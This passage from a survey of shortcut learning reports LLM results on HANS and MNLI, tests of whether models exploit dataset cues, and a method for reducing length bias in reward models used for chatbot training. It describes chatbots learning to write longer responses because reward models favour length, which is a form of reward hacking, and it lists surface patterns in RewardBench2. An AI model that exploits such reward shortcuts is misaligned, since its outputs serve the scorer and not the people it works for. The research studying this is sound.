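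Later scores come from different prompts and test samples, so they do not form a trend. Min, Yang and Wein reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (June 2025) that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without examples and about the same with five. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87%, which on its own would have looked like a successful remedy, but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made GPT-4o reject entailment more often.

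In November 2026, Alavi reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given no examples, scored 82.2% on HANS and 88.9% on the non-entailed pairs. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 67.7% on HANS and only 36.4% on the non-entailed pairs, although its MNLI accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 73.8% for the larger model. Because the models also differ in size, the HANS gap cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone, but the pattern matches what Utama and colleagues saw in RoBERTa. Training the smaller model on rewritten examples raised its HANS average by one to two points and its accuracy on the worst subset from 6% to about 15%.

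All these language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. HANS also tests only overlap. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) removes the nouns from NLI examples, which should make most examples impossible to solve. Systems that answered directly, including large language models, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. For a model with 90% accuracy, keeping half of its above-chance performance would mean scoring about 62% without the nouns.

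Memorised test data could have explained this, so the researchers wrote 368 new items. All eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers also removed function words. Large language models can therefore still exploit the cues in a dataset. It is still unknown whether models that reason before answering do the same.

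### Length preference in reward models

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adapted the product of experts to length bias in chatbot training. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning with a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Reward models tend to score longer responses higher, so the chatbot learns to write longer ones.

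The first change concerns the loss. A reward model has no fixed set of labels. It gives each response a score $r$, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If a bias-only model gives the scores $b_1$ and $b_2$, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them gives

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\bigl((r_1 + b_1) - (r_2 + b_2)\bigr)$$

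so the natural equivalent of the product is to add the scores. The paper's formula adds their logarithms instead, which only works for positive scores, and it is unclear how the code handles negative ones.

The second change is in the bias-only model, which does not receive length as a feature. Shen and colleagues used a language model with 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main one, and trained it at a higher learning rate. They added random noise to its token vectors, which should hide the meaning of the text but leave its length visible. The two models train together, and only the main one supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

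With a chatbot based on Alpaca, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average response length from 513 to 689, while the new reward model increased it only to 586. In a small human evaluation, people preferred the new chatbot's responses to the ordinary one's in 57% of comparisons, counting ties as half. GPT-4 rated them better in 60%. The method reduces the preference for length but doesn't remove it. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

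It is also doubtful that the bias-only model learned only length. In every comparison in the paper, its accuracy in picking the preferred response was within about one point of the main model's. Either it learned much more than length, or both models learned little besides length. Training a bias-only model on only the lengths of the two responses would show which explanation is right.

Preference data contain other shortcuts. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava applied their automatic search for surface patterns to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In one subset, length and formatting predicted the rejected response, the opposite of the usual preference for length. A teacherly opening sentence predicted the label in the mathematics subset, headings predicted it in the factuality subset, and apologetic refusals predicted it with 100% precision in the safety subset. The study did not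 test whether any reward model relies on these patterns, but a remedy aimed only at a preference for longer responses would not address most of them.
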